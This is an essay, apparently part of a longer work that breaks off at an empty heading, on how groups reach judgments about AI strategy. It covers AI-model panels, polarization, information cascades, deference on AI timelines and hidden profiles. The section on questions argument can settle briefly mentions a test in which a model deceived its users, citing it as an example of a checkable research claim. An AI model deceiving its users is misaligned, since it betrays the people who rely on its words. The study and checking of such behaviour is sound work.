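AI models can hold such discussions too, so a small organization might be tempted to consult a panel of them instead of colleagues. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the Buenos Aires procedure for three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models answered separately, then exchanged short chat messages until they agreed.

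In one study, 167 groups of models estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs. The groups' agreed answers had an average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, of 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of the models' separate answers. The improvement was smaller when the models saw one another's numbers without discussing them. In another study, 600 groups rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and their agreed ratings were slightly closer to the human reviewers' decisions than the average of the members' separate ratings. Discussion also improved forecasts of 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, where the groups did about as well as a betting market.

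When the researchers repeated the jar and paper studies with three copies of one model in each group, talking no longer helped. That fits Kohli's finding that models make many of the same mistakes, since copies of one model presumably share even more of them. A single model also often beat the mixed group. Google's did so on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's on the papers. The best argument for mixing models is that nobody could have known beforehand which one to pick.

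Requiring a panel to agree can make it less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to judge claims about little-known science and technology, after arranging for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. When three copies of one Claude model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In similar panels that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models.

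Reading a debate in which two AI models defended opposite answers raised the accuracy of the human judges in that experiment from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single AI model that defended one answer did not help them. When some of them then discussed the debate in groups of two to four, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Reading both sides seems to have given them most of the benefit that discussion could offer, although 58% is still not far above a coin toss.

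Shao mainly wanted to find out whether simulated groups could stand in for human ones. Shao gave each simulated member of a Wason group the starting answer of a real participant, then let the models talk. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51% ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in chat mode, and 96% of the time when the same model reasoned at length first. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern" to make it harder for the model to recall the famous answer. The reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

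An organization that asks several models to discuss a grant proposal should therefore read very little into their agreement. It also can't use the panel to predict how much its own staff would disagree. In a very small comparison on the ethics of using AI in hiring, Shao found the opposite error, with the simulated groups holding their opinions more firmly than the people did. A panel is more useful if its models come from different companies, answer separately before they see one another's messages, and name specific errors that a person can check. Most of the models in these experiments were small or are no longer the latest. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but they may still make the same mistakes as one another.

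### The parts of AI strategy that argument can settle

On many questions in AI strategy, a person who is right can show it. If a forecaster makes a mistake in deriving a date from a measured speed-up in research, anyone who can follow the derivation can find it, and only one colleague needs to. If a researcher reports that a model deceived its users in a test, a colleague can ask whether the model did the same without the instruction that hinted at deception, and the researcher can run that test. Likewise, a critic could show that the AI Futures Project's three August methods shared one model, without having to persuade anyone that the dates were wrong.

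Deciding whether to cooperate with an AI company involves some factual questions, such as whether the company has ever blocked an evaluator from publishing a finding and how many days evaluators had with its last model before release. People who disagree about cooperation can look up the answers together, and may find that part of their disagreement was about a fact. They will still have to weigh the facts against each other.

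## Group polarization: how like-minded discussion moves opinion

Colleagues who exchange arguments can catch one another's mistakes, but when nearly all of them start on the same side of a question, they tend to end up more extreme in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. The name is confusing because in politics "polarization" usually means that people move apart. *Knowledge through social networks* (2024) distinguishes the two senses and notes that they often conflict. A group that moves together toward one extreme usually disagrees less internally than before.

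### From the risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student, asked people to advise characters choosing between a safe option and a riskier, more rewarding one. An engineer, for example, could keep a steady job or join a new company that might fail. Each participant named the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk. Small groups then discussed the stories and agreed on answers. The groups usually accepted more risk than their average member had, though psychologists had expected them to settle near the average. Other researchers found this "risky shift" in a dozen countries and showed that people's own answers also moved after a short discussion.

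Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) recount that later studies also found shifts away from risk. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect did not depend on risk. According to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, they asked 140 male secondary-school students about then French president Charles de Gaulle and about Americans. The students began with a good opinion of de Gaulle and a poor one of Americans, and discussion strengthened both opinions.

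Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, call any difference between a group's average attitude before and after discussion a choice shift. Group polarization is a choice shift in the direction the group already leaned. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, write it as

P = (A₂ − A₁) × S

where A₁ is the group's average before discussion and A₂ its average afterwards. S is +1 if A₁ lies above the neutral point of the scale and −1 if it lies below. A positive P means that the group polarized, and a negative P that it moderated. Sunstein gives an example on a scale from zero (no chance of a terrorist attack next year) to eight (certainty). A group whose median answer is six will usually settle on seven, and a group whose median is three will usually settle on two.

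P measures an average, so it can be positive even if nobody moves beyond the group's most extreme starting view. Suppose eight colleagues start at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and two start at 2, for an average of 6. If the eight persuade the two, the average rises to 7. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude reviewed several experiments and proposed that much of the effect comes from minorities joining majorities in this way, although in one study individual positions did become more extreme.

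The formula also needs a neutral point, which is harder to choose for a forecast than for an opinion about de Gaulle. If the neutral point is 50% and a team's average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 20% to 30%, this counts as moderation. Most people would say the team was already alarmed and became more so. Anyone looking for polarization in such estimates has to choose a reference point, such as the average estimate of informed outsiders, before seeing the results.

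### Why the average moves

Sunstein lists polarization as the last of four ways deliberation fails. The others are the amplification of errors that most members already make, hidden profiles (facts that stay with the one person who knows them) and cascades, in which people follow earlier speakers instead of their own information. He thinks the main cause of polarization is the arguments available to the group. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments they know will support that side.

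Suppose ten staff at an AI safety organization are estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Between them they know ten arguments, eight alarming and two reassuring, and each argument is known to three people. Six people know two alarming arguments and one reassuring one, and the other four know three alarming ones. Without any arguments, everyone would say 50%. Each alarming argument multiplies a person's estimated odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5.

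Six people therefore start at 60% and four at 77%, for an average of 67%. They then share their arguments until everyone has heard all ten. The two reassuring arguments cancel two of the eight alarming ones, which leaves six. The odds become 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, and everyone now says 92%. Nobody exaggerated or tried to please anyone. The estimates rose because each person had heard only three of the arguments before the discussion, and most of the ten were alarming.

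The same mechanism makes staff complacent when the arguments available to a meeting are mostly reassuring, for example eight reassuring arguments and two alarming ones.

| Stock of arguments | Members before | Average before | Everyone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 alarming, 2 reassuring | six at 60%, four at 77% | 67% | 92% |
| 2 alarming, 8 reassuring | six at 40%, four at 23% | 33% | 8% |

People also adjust when they learn where others stand. Someone who thinks they take AI risk more seriously than most may find out in a meeting that 70% is an ordinary estimate there. They may raise their own estimate to stay on the side their colleagues admire or to avoid disapproval. Agreement also makes people more confident. A person who is unsure often stays near the middle of the scale, and may move outward on learning that others share their view, even if they hear no new reasons for it.

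Repetition also contributes to polarization. Brauer and colleagues varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People who stated their opinion more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members used one another's arguments.

Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of comparison by studying evenly divided groups. The two halves should move further apart if people mainly compare themselves with others on their own side, and closer together if they mainly respond to arguments, because each half hears reasons it did not have. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students, in which the halves moved much closer together. The students also showed ordinary polarization, but it was small by comparison. In the example above, if the group at 92% met the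 group at 8%, their arguments would balance and everyone would move to 50%.

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that persuasive arguments are enough to explain polarization and that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their critics replied that comparison gives people the motive to shift and that arguments make shifting easier. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) cites Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, among other works, for the now common view that both processes operate. But *Meta-analysis* (2024) still uses the dispute as an example of an unresolved theoretical question.

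Neither theory can predict how far a particular group will move. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects that both theories predict polarization in any like-minded group that discusses a matter of judgment, regardless of how its members' opinions are initially distributed.

### Like-minded citizens in Colorado

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in like-minded groups. Participants from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, and those from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, became more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

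In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) emphasized that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more uniform after discussion. Participants were therefore probably not just changing what they said in front of the group. But the sample was small (63 people), and because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether participants' judgment got better or worse.

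Sunstein reports a similar pattern among American federal appeals judges, whose job is to weigh arguments, in public and in real cases. They usually sit in panels of three, and they vote more ideologically when presidents of the same party appointed all three.

### Groups that don't polarize

The political scientist James Fishkin has run discussions that often have the opposite effect. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts who disagree. Participants answer an anonymous questionnaire before and after. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one of Fishkin's deliberations, Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of the Republicans had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, and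 the evidence they heard contradicted both beliefs.

Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin, combined 21 of these polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed, they found that groups polarized in 45.4% of 2,601 cases, and the average shift was slightly toward the middle. Individual opinions still changed, with the average participant's answer moving by about a fifth of the scale. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and he attributed this to the materials they receive.

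*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, January 2026) analyzes two large online polls that Stanford researchers ran with Meta, one about virtual worlds and the other about generative AI. It compares participants with control groups who only filled in the questionnaire twice. Discussion increased the spread of opinion on 39% of the questions in 2022 and 9% in 2023, compared with 3% and 2% among the controls. Participants who began with extreme views softened them slightly more than the controls did. The spread of opinion across thousands of participants is a different measure from P, but the results show that discussion in mixed, well-briefed groups does not always shift opinion in the same direction. The paper also cites a review of eighty earlier papers on deliberation and political polarization, about half of which found an increase and half a decrease.

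Transcripts from a third Stanford event, covering 116 groups at American colleges, fit poorly with the argument-pool theory, which holds that new arguments shift opinion. Groups moved toward whichever side their speakers supported more, and so did members who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples, but whether a point was new to the discussion made no detectable difference. However, an AI model scored each statement for novelty and may have misjudged some, and the results are correlational.

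Strategy meetings at AI safety organizations lack most of the features that Luskin and colleagues credit for their results. Their polls assign people to groups at random, discourage votes and shows of hands, and don't require a group decision. An organization hires partly for shared values, gets much of its briefing from its own staff, and has to decide something by the end of the meeting. Sunstein argues in *On a danger of deliberative democracy* that polarization is worse when people share an identity and meet regularly without hearing competing views.

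Nobody appears to have measured polarization inside an AI safety organization. Longtime colleagues may show little further polarization because they have already heard one another's arguments. In the worked example, a second meeting would leave everyone at 92%. New staff probably shift the most, in their first months. If so, a study of a single meeting between longtime colleagues would find little polarization even if each of them had shifted a long way since joining.

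### Is the shift a mistake?

The 92% in the example could be the right answer. If the ten arguments are independent and are the only good ones, the staff were badly informed at 67% and the meeting corrected them. But suppose there are six more reassuring arguments, as good as the others, that nobody in the field has looked for. The arguments would then balance, the right estimate would be 50%, and the meeting would have moved the group from 17 points too high to 42. The staff would notice no difference between the two cases. In this way, polarization can lead even rational people to an extremism they cannot justify, as Sunstein (2006) warned in *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets*.

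Luskin and colleagues similarly compare people's attitudes with those the same people would hold after unlimited information and reflection. If ignorance or inattention has kept people too close to the middle, a good discussion should move them away from it.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that the stock of arguments about AI risk is lopsided for reasons unrelated to the truth. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, he wrote, and no community has spent the same effort on arguments against. He quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this to Christian apologetics, where far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded person who reads both sides will think the defenders are winning.

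The same forecaster explains how this happens without anyone being dishonest. People who find the case for AI risk absurd usually go and do something else, and few spend years developing their objections. The objections they do offer are quick, and the field has good answers to them. The forecaster grants that this doesn't make the field wrong, since defenders of evolution also built up many replies to creationists. Sempere adds that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk, and that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more likely to adopt unusual beliefs, true or false.

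A commenter who did research communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for very high estimates of AI risk, replied to Sempere at length. The commenter said that people had perhaps put even more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower and better suited to winning casual arguments. The field was also old enough, in the commenter's view, that even a tenfold difference in effort would matter little, because the thousandth argument adds much less than the tenth. The commenter added that someone who sincerely believes the risk is extreme will write mostly about reasons for thinking so. The commenter had published a list of reasons to worry less, and warned Sempere against a rule under which no sincere belief in high risk could ever count as credible.

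Sempere answered that he was not accusing anyone of hiding arguments, since the filtering could happen across a community whose members were all sincere. He said he would still change his mind in response to experiments, proofs or very compelling arguments, but much less in response to fuzzy ones.

The reply is right that a lopsided stock of arguments proves nothing by itself, because we would expect one whether the risk is high or the search was biased. The point about diminishing returns is weaker. It suggests that the search for alarming arguments is nearly finished, but if the search for reassuring ones was shallow, as the commenter says, good ones are more likely to remain. Sempere's wider doubts have held up less well. He gave only about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible and affordable by 2070, which now looks low, but the argument about selection doesn't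 depend on that number.

An organization can learn something about why its members' opinions shift by having them write down their estimates and reasons before and after a discussion. Someone who has gone from 60% to 90% should be able to name the new argument or fact behind the change. If several people can't, social comparison or added confidence probably moved them.

The written reasons also let the group remove duplicates. Suppose the eight alarming arguments in the example are really four, each stated in two ways. The two reassuring arguments cancel two of those four, which leaves odds of 1.5², so the staff should have finished at 69%. Almost all of the rise from 67% to 92% would then come from counting the same reasons twice.

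None of this would uncover an argument that nobody present has thought of. To find one, an organization could pay a capable skeptic to develop the opposing case. Sempere's colleague thinks skeptics might have a much stronger case if they spent years on it, so a few weeks would probably not be enough. The organization could also give the complete list of arguments to people who lean the other way. If they move most of the distance toward the organization's estimate, the arguments are persuading them. If they hardly move, colleagues' influence is keeping either them or the organization's staff from changing their views, and the two groups need to talk to each other.

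## Information cascades and deference to a few forecasters

In the polarization examples, people changed their minds because they heard one another's arguments. But colleagues often hear only a conclusion, such as that the director thinks a grant is worth making or that a well-known forecaster expects AI to automate AI research in 2027. Each person can be sensible to go along with it, and the group can still end up knowing very little. Economists call the resulting run of agreement an information cascade.

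### A queue of verdicts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models information cascades as people making decisions one after another. Suppose the staff of a small funder take turns judging whether a proposal is good, and that it is initially as likely to be good as bad.

1. Each person privately receives one piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability p, a little or a lot above one half. One person's evidence has no bearing on whether another's is right.
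2. Each person sees the verdicts of everyone earlier in the queue, but not their evidence.
3. Each person gives the verdict that is more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely.

Ana goes first and has only her own evidence to follow. If Ben's evidence supports Ana's verdict, he repeats it. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel and he tosses a coin. Now suppose both have said yes, and Chloe's evidence points to no. Ana must have had favorable evidence, and Ben probably did too, though he may have tossed a coin. Together their verdicts outweigh Chloe's single piece of evidence, so she says yes. She would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so the next person learns nothing from her verdict. That person is in the same position as Chloe and also says yes, as does everyone after.

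The chance that the staff reach the right verdict depends on the first two people to give their views. Suppose the proposal is good.

| Ana and Ben's verdicts | Probability | At p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | p × (p + (1 − p)/2) = p(p + 1)/2 | 0.48 |
| Both no | (1 − p) × ((1 − p) + p/2) = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 | 0.28 |
| One of each | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |

If Ana and Ben disagree, their evidence cancels and Chloe is in the position Ana was in. A split therefore only delays the cascade, and the chance of a correct one is the first probability divided by the sum of the first two:

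p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

At p = 0.6 this is 0.48/0.76, or about 63%. The table compares the queue with eleven people who vote separately and go with the majority.

| Chance that one person's evidence is right | Cascade is correct | Majority of 11 separate votes is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% |
| 60% | 63% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |

The queue is barely more accurate than one person judging alone, and making it longer doesn't help. If people could see one another's evidence as well as their verdicts, those far back in a long queue would almost always be right. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), showed that a queue in which people see only verdicts always achieves less than half of that possible gain in accuracy, and about 8% of it at p = 0.6.

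An outsider can't tell any of this from the verdicts. If eleven people had each said yes separately, based on evidence that is right 60% of the time, the proposal would be about 99% likely to be good, but eleven yeses from the queue make it only 63% likely. Chloe and everyone like her, whose own evidence is against the proposal, think it has only a 53% chance of being good and still say yes.

The order of the evidence matters as well as the amount. If Ana and Ben hold the only two favorable pieces, the funder will approve a proposal that the other nine have reason to reject. But agreement based on so little evidence is easy to overturn. If someone circulates one more unfavorable fact, even one no stronger than the evidence each person already holds, the next person with unfavorable private evidence will say no. When a community's opinion changes abruptly, its earlier agreement may have rested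 on just as little evidence.

### What people do in experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from one of two urns, then publicly guessed which urn it came from, and earned money for a correct guess. Later participants followed the early guesses in most of the rounds where they had good reason to, even when their own draw pointed to the other urn.

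Other experimenters doubted that participants were reasoning as the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than the model did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments and found that when following others would have been the better choice, participants stuck with their own signal most of the time. The average participant abandoned it only when the odds against it were worse than two to one, though anything worse than even should have been enough.

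That finding needed correcting because Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the draws from the data, although the experimenters had set it themselves. Using the true values and 30,683 decisions, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found that participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. They also earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them. Participants still relied too much on their own evidence, but this reduced their earnings less than it had first seemed.

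Real people therefore only partly fit the simple story, in which sensible people drop their own evidence after two matching verdicts. Sticking with their own evidence costs them money, but the people behind them can still learn from their verdicts what they know. If everyone in the funder's queue followed their own evidence whenever the two sides tied, the chance of a correct cascade at p = 0.6 would rise from 63% to 69%.

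People also give more weight to their own evidence when they can talk. In *Not Learning from Others* (2026), Conlon, Mani and colleagues had pairs of participants in Chennai estimate how many of an urn's 20 balls were red. Each participant drew some balls privately, and then the two discussed what they had seen. They shared the winnings, so neither had a reason to hide anything. Their guesses responded 54% less to a partner's draws than to their own, and they underweighted a partner's draws even when sitting beside the partner and watching. In a larger online experiment the gap was 17%, and it almost vanished when participants no longer had to click a button to produce their own draws. A researcher who has spent a month on a question may similarly underweight a colleague's equally good evidence.

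Other experiments show people relying too much on each other's choices. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which groups of four chose simultaneously after seeing earlier groups' choices. The second group's choices already reflect the first group's, so anyone who adds up all eight counts the first group's evidence several times. Participants rarely allowed for this, and they would have done much better if they had ignored everyone else.

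Copying helped people in Agranov and colleagues' own experiment. Groups of eight guessed an urn's color twenty times, and each person got a new draw after every guess. When all the draws were public, people who could also see one another's guesses did better than people who couldn't, although the guesses contained no new evidence. They copied mostly when there were nearly as many red draws as green, so the others' guesses probably saved them from miscounting.

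Participants who saw the others' guesses but not their draws did better than people working alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When the draws were public too, the larger groups did better. If this carries over to an AI safety organization, hiring more people would add little unless they shared their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### The staff meeting as a queue

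When staff give their verdicts in turn at a meeting, the first speaker has the most influence, and the group can be less accurate if that speaker is slightly more expert than the others. Suppose Ana speaks first and her evidence is right 61% of the time, while everyone else's is right 60% of the time. Ben, who speaks second, follows her even when his own evidence disagrees, because hers is stronger. Everyone after him does the same, so the whole staff are right 61% of the time. If Ana's evidence were only as good as Ben's, he would have a tie to break whenever they disagreed and might go with his own evidence, and the staff would be right 63% of the time.

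Some courts guard against this by having junior judges vote first, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, and present-day US Navy courts. This rule isn't always best, however. When speakers want to appear well informed, they may hold back what they know in any speaking order. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani (2001) concluded that a committee of more able experts can do worse than a less able one because its members herd more.

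People also comment on a shared document in sequence. If a director writes "looks good to me" on Monday, a colleague who opens the document on Thursday reads that before forming a view, and adds an approval that the next reader will count as a second opinion. Asking for a probability instead of an approval helps. In the model, cascades form because yes-or-no answers hide small differences in what people believe. If two colleagues have written 70% and a third writes 55%, readers can see some doubt that a third "yes" would have hidden.

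The comparison fails in places, because Chloe can ask Ben why he said yes and ignore his answer if he admits that he tossed a coin. When everyone explains what they saw, the group is pooling evidence again. But a commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they have deferred to the speaker. Listeners also don't know which counterarguments the speaker left out.

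People in a meeting can also wait before speaking, which isn't possible in the model. Those with strong evidence have less to learn by waiting, so an early comment may deserve extra weight. But someone may also comment early just because they are less busy. And if everyone waits to see what the others think, nobody shares their evidence.

Finally, the model gives each person separate evidence. If colleagues' errors correlate, even the majority of eleven would do worse than 75%.

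### Whom people follow on AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are especially prone to cascades, because almost everyone in the field needs one and few people have time to build one. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an EA Forum post from October 2022, suggested that people might be treating each other's dates as independent impressions when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make people too sure of their dates and lead groups of friends to settle on similar ones for no good reason.

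In an opt-in survey, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents named their own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the "bio anchors" report, which estimated when training runs would use enough computing power to match biological benchmarks such as the human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Counting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order only slightly.

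The organizers also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, and put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one group. Three of the five leading names may therefore represent fewer than three independent judgments.

The survey can't show how common such deference was. Anyone who saw the announcement could answer, and people who had thought hard about timelines may have been more likely to respond. The organizers did not ask how much weight respondents gave each person they named. One commenter on the results suspected that more people claimed to have their own view because it was fashionable, and another observed that even an anonymous respondent may dislike admitting to having no view. A person who changes one input in Cotra's report could also reasonably describe the result as either deference or their own view. The survey is four years old, and Kokotajlo's forecasts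 have since become much better known through *AI 2027*.

It also didn't trace the chains, which can be long. Another EA Forum commenter remembered asking around in 2018, when more than a dozen people were saying that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the number of people repeating his claim was no reason to believe it.

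### The case for deferring, and its limits

Cotton-Barratt (2022) argues in *Deferring* that on most questions we can find someone whose judgment would be better than ours if they knew the facts we know. If we mainly want the right answer and are willing to find that person, we should use their judgment. Forecasting aggregates and prediction markets have also beaten most individuals who thought they could do better. A researcher who needs a date for planning a two-year project would be foolish to ignore these sources and derive one from scratch.

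It is hard to choose which forecaster to defer to. After Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die from misaligned AI, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably destroy humanity. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build a transhuman AI by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to write an AI that would improve itself and transform the world almost at once.

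Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. They also differ in strength, because the first two predictions had dates and failed, while the third was only partly wrong. AI does now speed up AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic implies, but over months and in companies with enormous amounts of computing power.

One critic replied that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record, so scoring people on past claims favors those who made few claims or repeated the consensus. If everyone then defers to these cautious people, original thinkers lose their influence. The critic also thought Yudkowsky overconfident, but said that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that whose probabilities to adopt was a separate question, and that the field already took AI risk seriously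 by then, leaving people to choose between probabilities like 5% and 99%. Garfinkel's argument is stronger on that choice, because someone can be the first to see a danger and still misjudge its size. Garfinkel later conceded that the post had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's long experience against the failed predictions.

In March 2026 another contributor to the EA Forum described giving up on choosing which forecaster to believe. So many clever people had spent thousands of hours on AI timelines that the writer saw no way to improve on their forecasts or rank them, and considered, half joking, rolling a die to pick one. The writer came to think this was a mistake, even though a newcomer is unlikely to beat the experts, because someone who has copied a date can't tell which news should change it. Forecasting surveys and markets also get worse as more of their participants copy one another.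 Even choosing whom to trust takes some knowledge of the subject, since preferring forecasters with good records over company leaders with inside information is a judgment about what matters. The writer still defers, but only after thinking about the question.

Anyone who at the start of 2026 adopted Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding, and didn't check it again, would have been about two years off Kokotajlo's current estimate by August. Cotton-Barratt lists this kind of delay among the drawbacks of long chains of deference, and thinks it is safer for a whole group to rely openly on one expert report, because everyone can see what the group is doing.

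Staff can defer to a decision without adopting the belief behind it. An organization may need to plan as if AI will automate research by 2028, and staff can carry out that plan while doubting the date. Cotton-Barratt argues that leaders in effective altruism are often reluctant to ask people to follow a decision those people doubt. Social pressure to share the belief then replaces the request, and this pressure coordinates people less well and harms their judgment more. A director who says "we're planning for 2028, and you needn't agree" gets staff to follow the plan without biasing their next forecast.

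### Saying which view you are giving

The usual remedy is for people to report their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered view, and to name anyone they are deferring to. Suppose two new colleagues join Ana, Ben and Chloe, who had earlier made separate forecasts of 14, 22 and 36 months.

| | Independent impression | All-things-considered view | Deferring to |
|---|---|---|---|
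| Ana | 14 months | 20 months | Ben and Chloe, partly |
| Ben | 22 months | 22 months | nobody |
| Chloe | 36 months | 30 months | Ben, partly |
| Dev | none | 22 months | Ben |
| Elena | none | 22 months | Dev |

In the all-things-considered column, three of the five agree on exactly 22 months, but the other columns show that only Ben reached that number independently. They also show that Elena may not know whose forecast she is using. The organization can now average the three independent impressions or ask Ben how he reached his number. When Ben changes his mind, Dev and Elena will know that they need to update their forecasts too.

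A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay suggested that the view a person should rely on depends on their role. People who make high-stakes decisions should use all available evidence, including what others believe. Experts with many followers should be slow to adjust toward other experts, because their followers would then count the same opinions twice.

This works only if "none" is an acceptable answer. *When reporting AI timelines* suggests phrases that make that answer easier to give, such as "I honestly don't know who to defer to". A new employee is unlikely to write that if the director seems to expect a date.

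The two views are also hard to separate. Robin Hanson raised the problem in 2009, when members of the rationality community were first working out the distinction. He compared someone who has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia with someone who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, and asked which of them has an impression of their own. After several years in the same office, people may forget which of their beliefs came from a colleague. A forecast they wrote in their first week, before hearing everyone else's, would be a better record than their memory.

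## Hidden profiles: facts that never reach the table

If colleagues say whose views they are deferring to, an organization can see how many people have judged a question for themselves, but not whether they used the right facts. Suppose an AI company offers a small evaluator early access to its next model, and Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide whether to accept. All three have read the offer and see four good reasons to say yes: they would test the model before release, the company would pay for the computing, the project would attract publicity, and the evaluator could end the contract at any time. Each also knows two things that the others don't.

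- Ana ran the last project with this company. It approved her report two months late and asked her to cut a finding.
- Ben manages the engineers. Two of them plan to leave in the spring, and the evaluator's testing software doesn't run on the company's systems.
- Chloe talks to other evaluators. One had only five days with the company's last model, and another got no answers to its follow-up questions.

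| | Reasons to accept | Reasons to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all three | 4 | 0 |
| Known only to Ana | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to Ben | 0 | 2 |
| Known only to Chloe | 0 | 2 |
| What each person sees | 4 | 2 |
| What the three know together | 4 | 6 |

If every reason counts equally, each person's reasons favor accepting by four to two, but their combined reasons favor declining by six to four. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. A vote or an average of their separate judgments would give the wrong answer, even though nobody has deferred to anyone or reasoned badly. This is the clearest case in which discussion could beat the statistical group, because the three can find the better option only by telling one another what they know.

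### The student caucus

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested whether groups pool information that only some members have. They had students act as a political caucus and choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups of four, every student read all the information. In the others, each student read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, though the group together still had all the information.

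When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the students held different facts, only 18% of 38 groups did, even though the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. In the groups whose members had all read descriptions that favored B, discussion raised private support for B from 61% to 75%. Of the 38 groups, the seven that chose A each included at least two members who had favored A from the start.

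Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod later combined 65 studies of this kind in a meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024). *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members wanted the same thing from the decision and earned money for choosing well, but still chose the worse option most of the time.

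These experiments measure how groups do when the shared facts mislead them, not how often that happens, because the researchers chose which facts everyone would read. If the shared facts had been a fair sample, most students would have favored A before they met, and talking would have done little harm. Stasser and Titus called A the best candidate because the group's combined information favored A, but a real group's combined information can be incomplete.

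### Why the shared facts win

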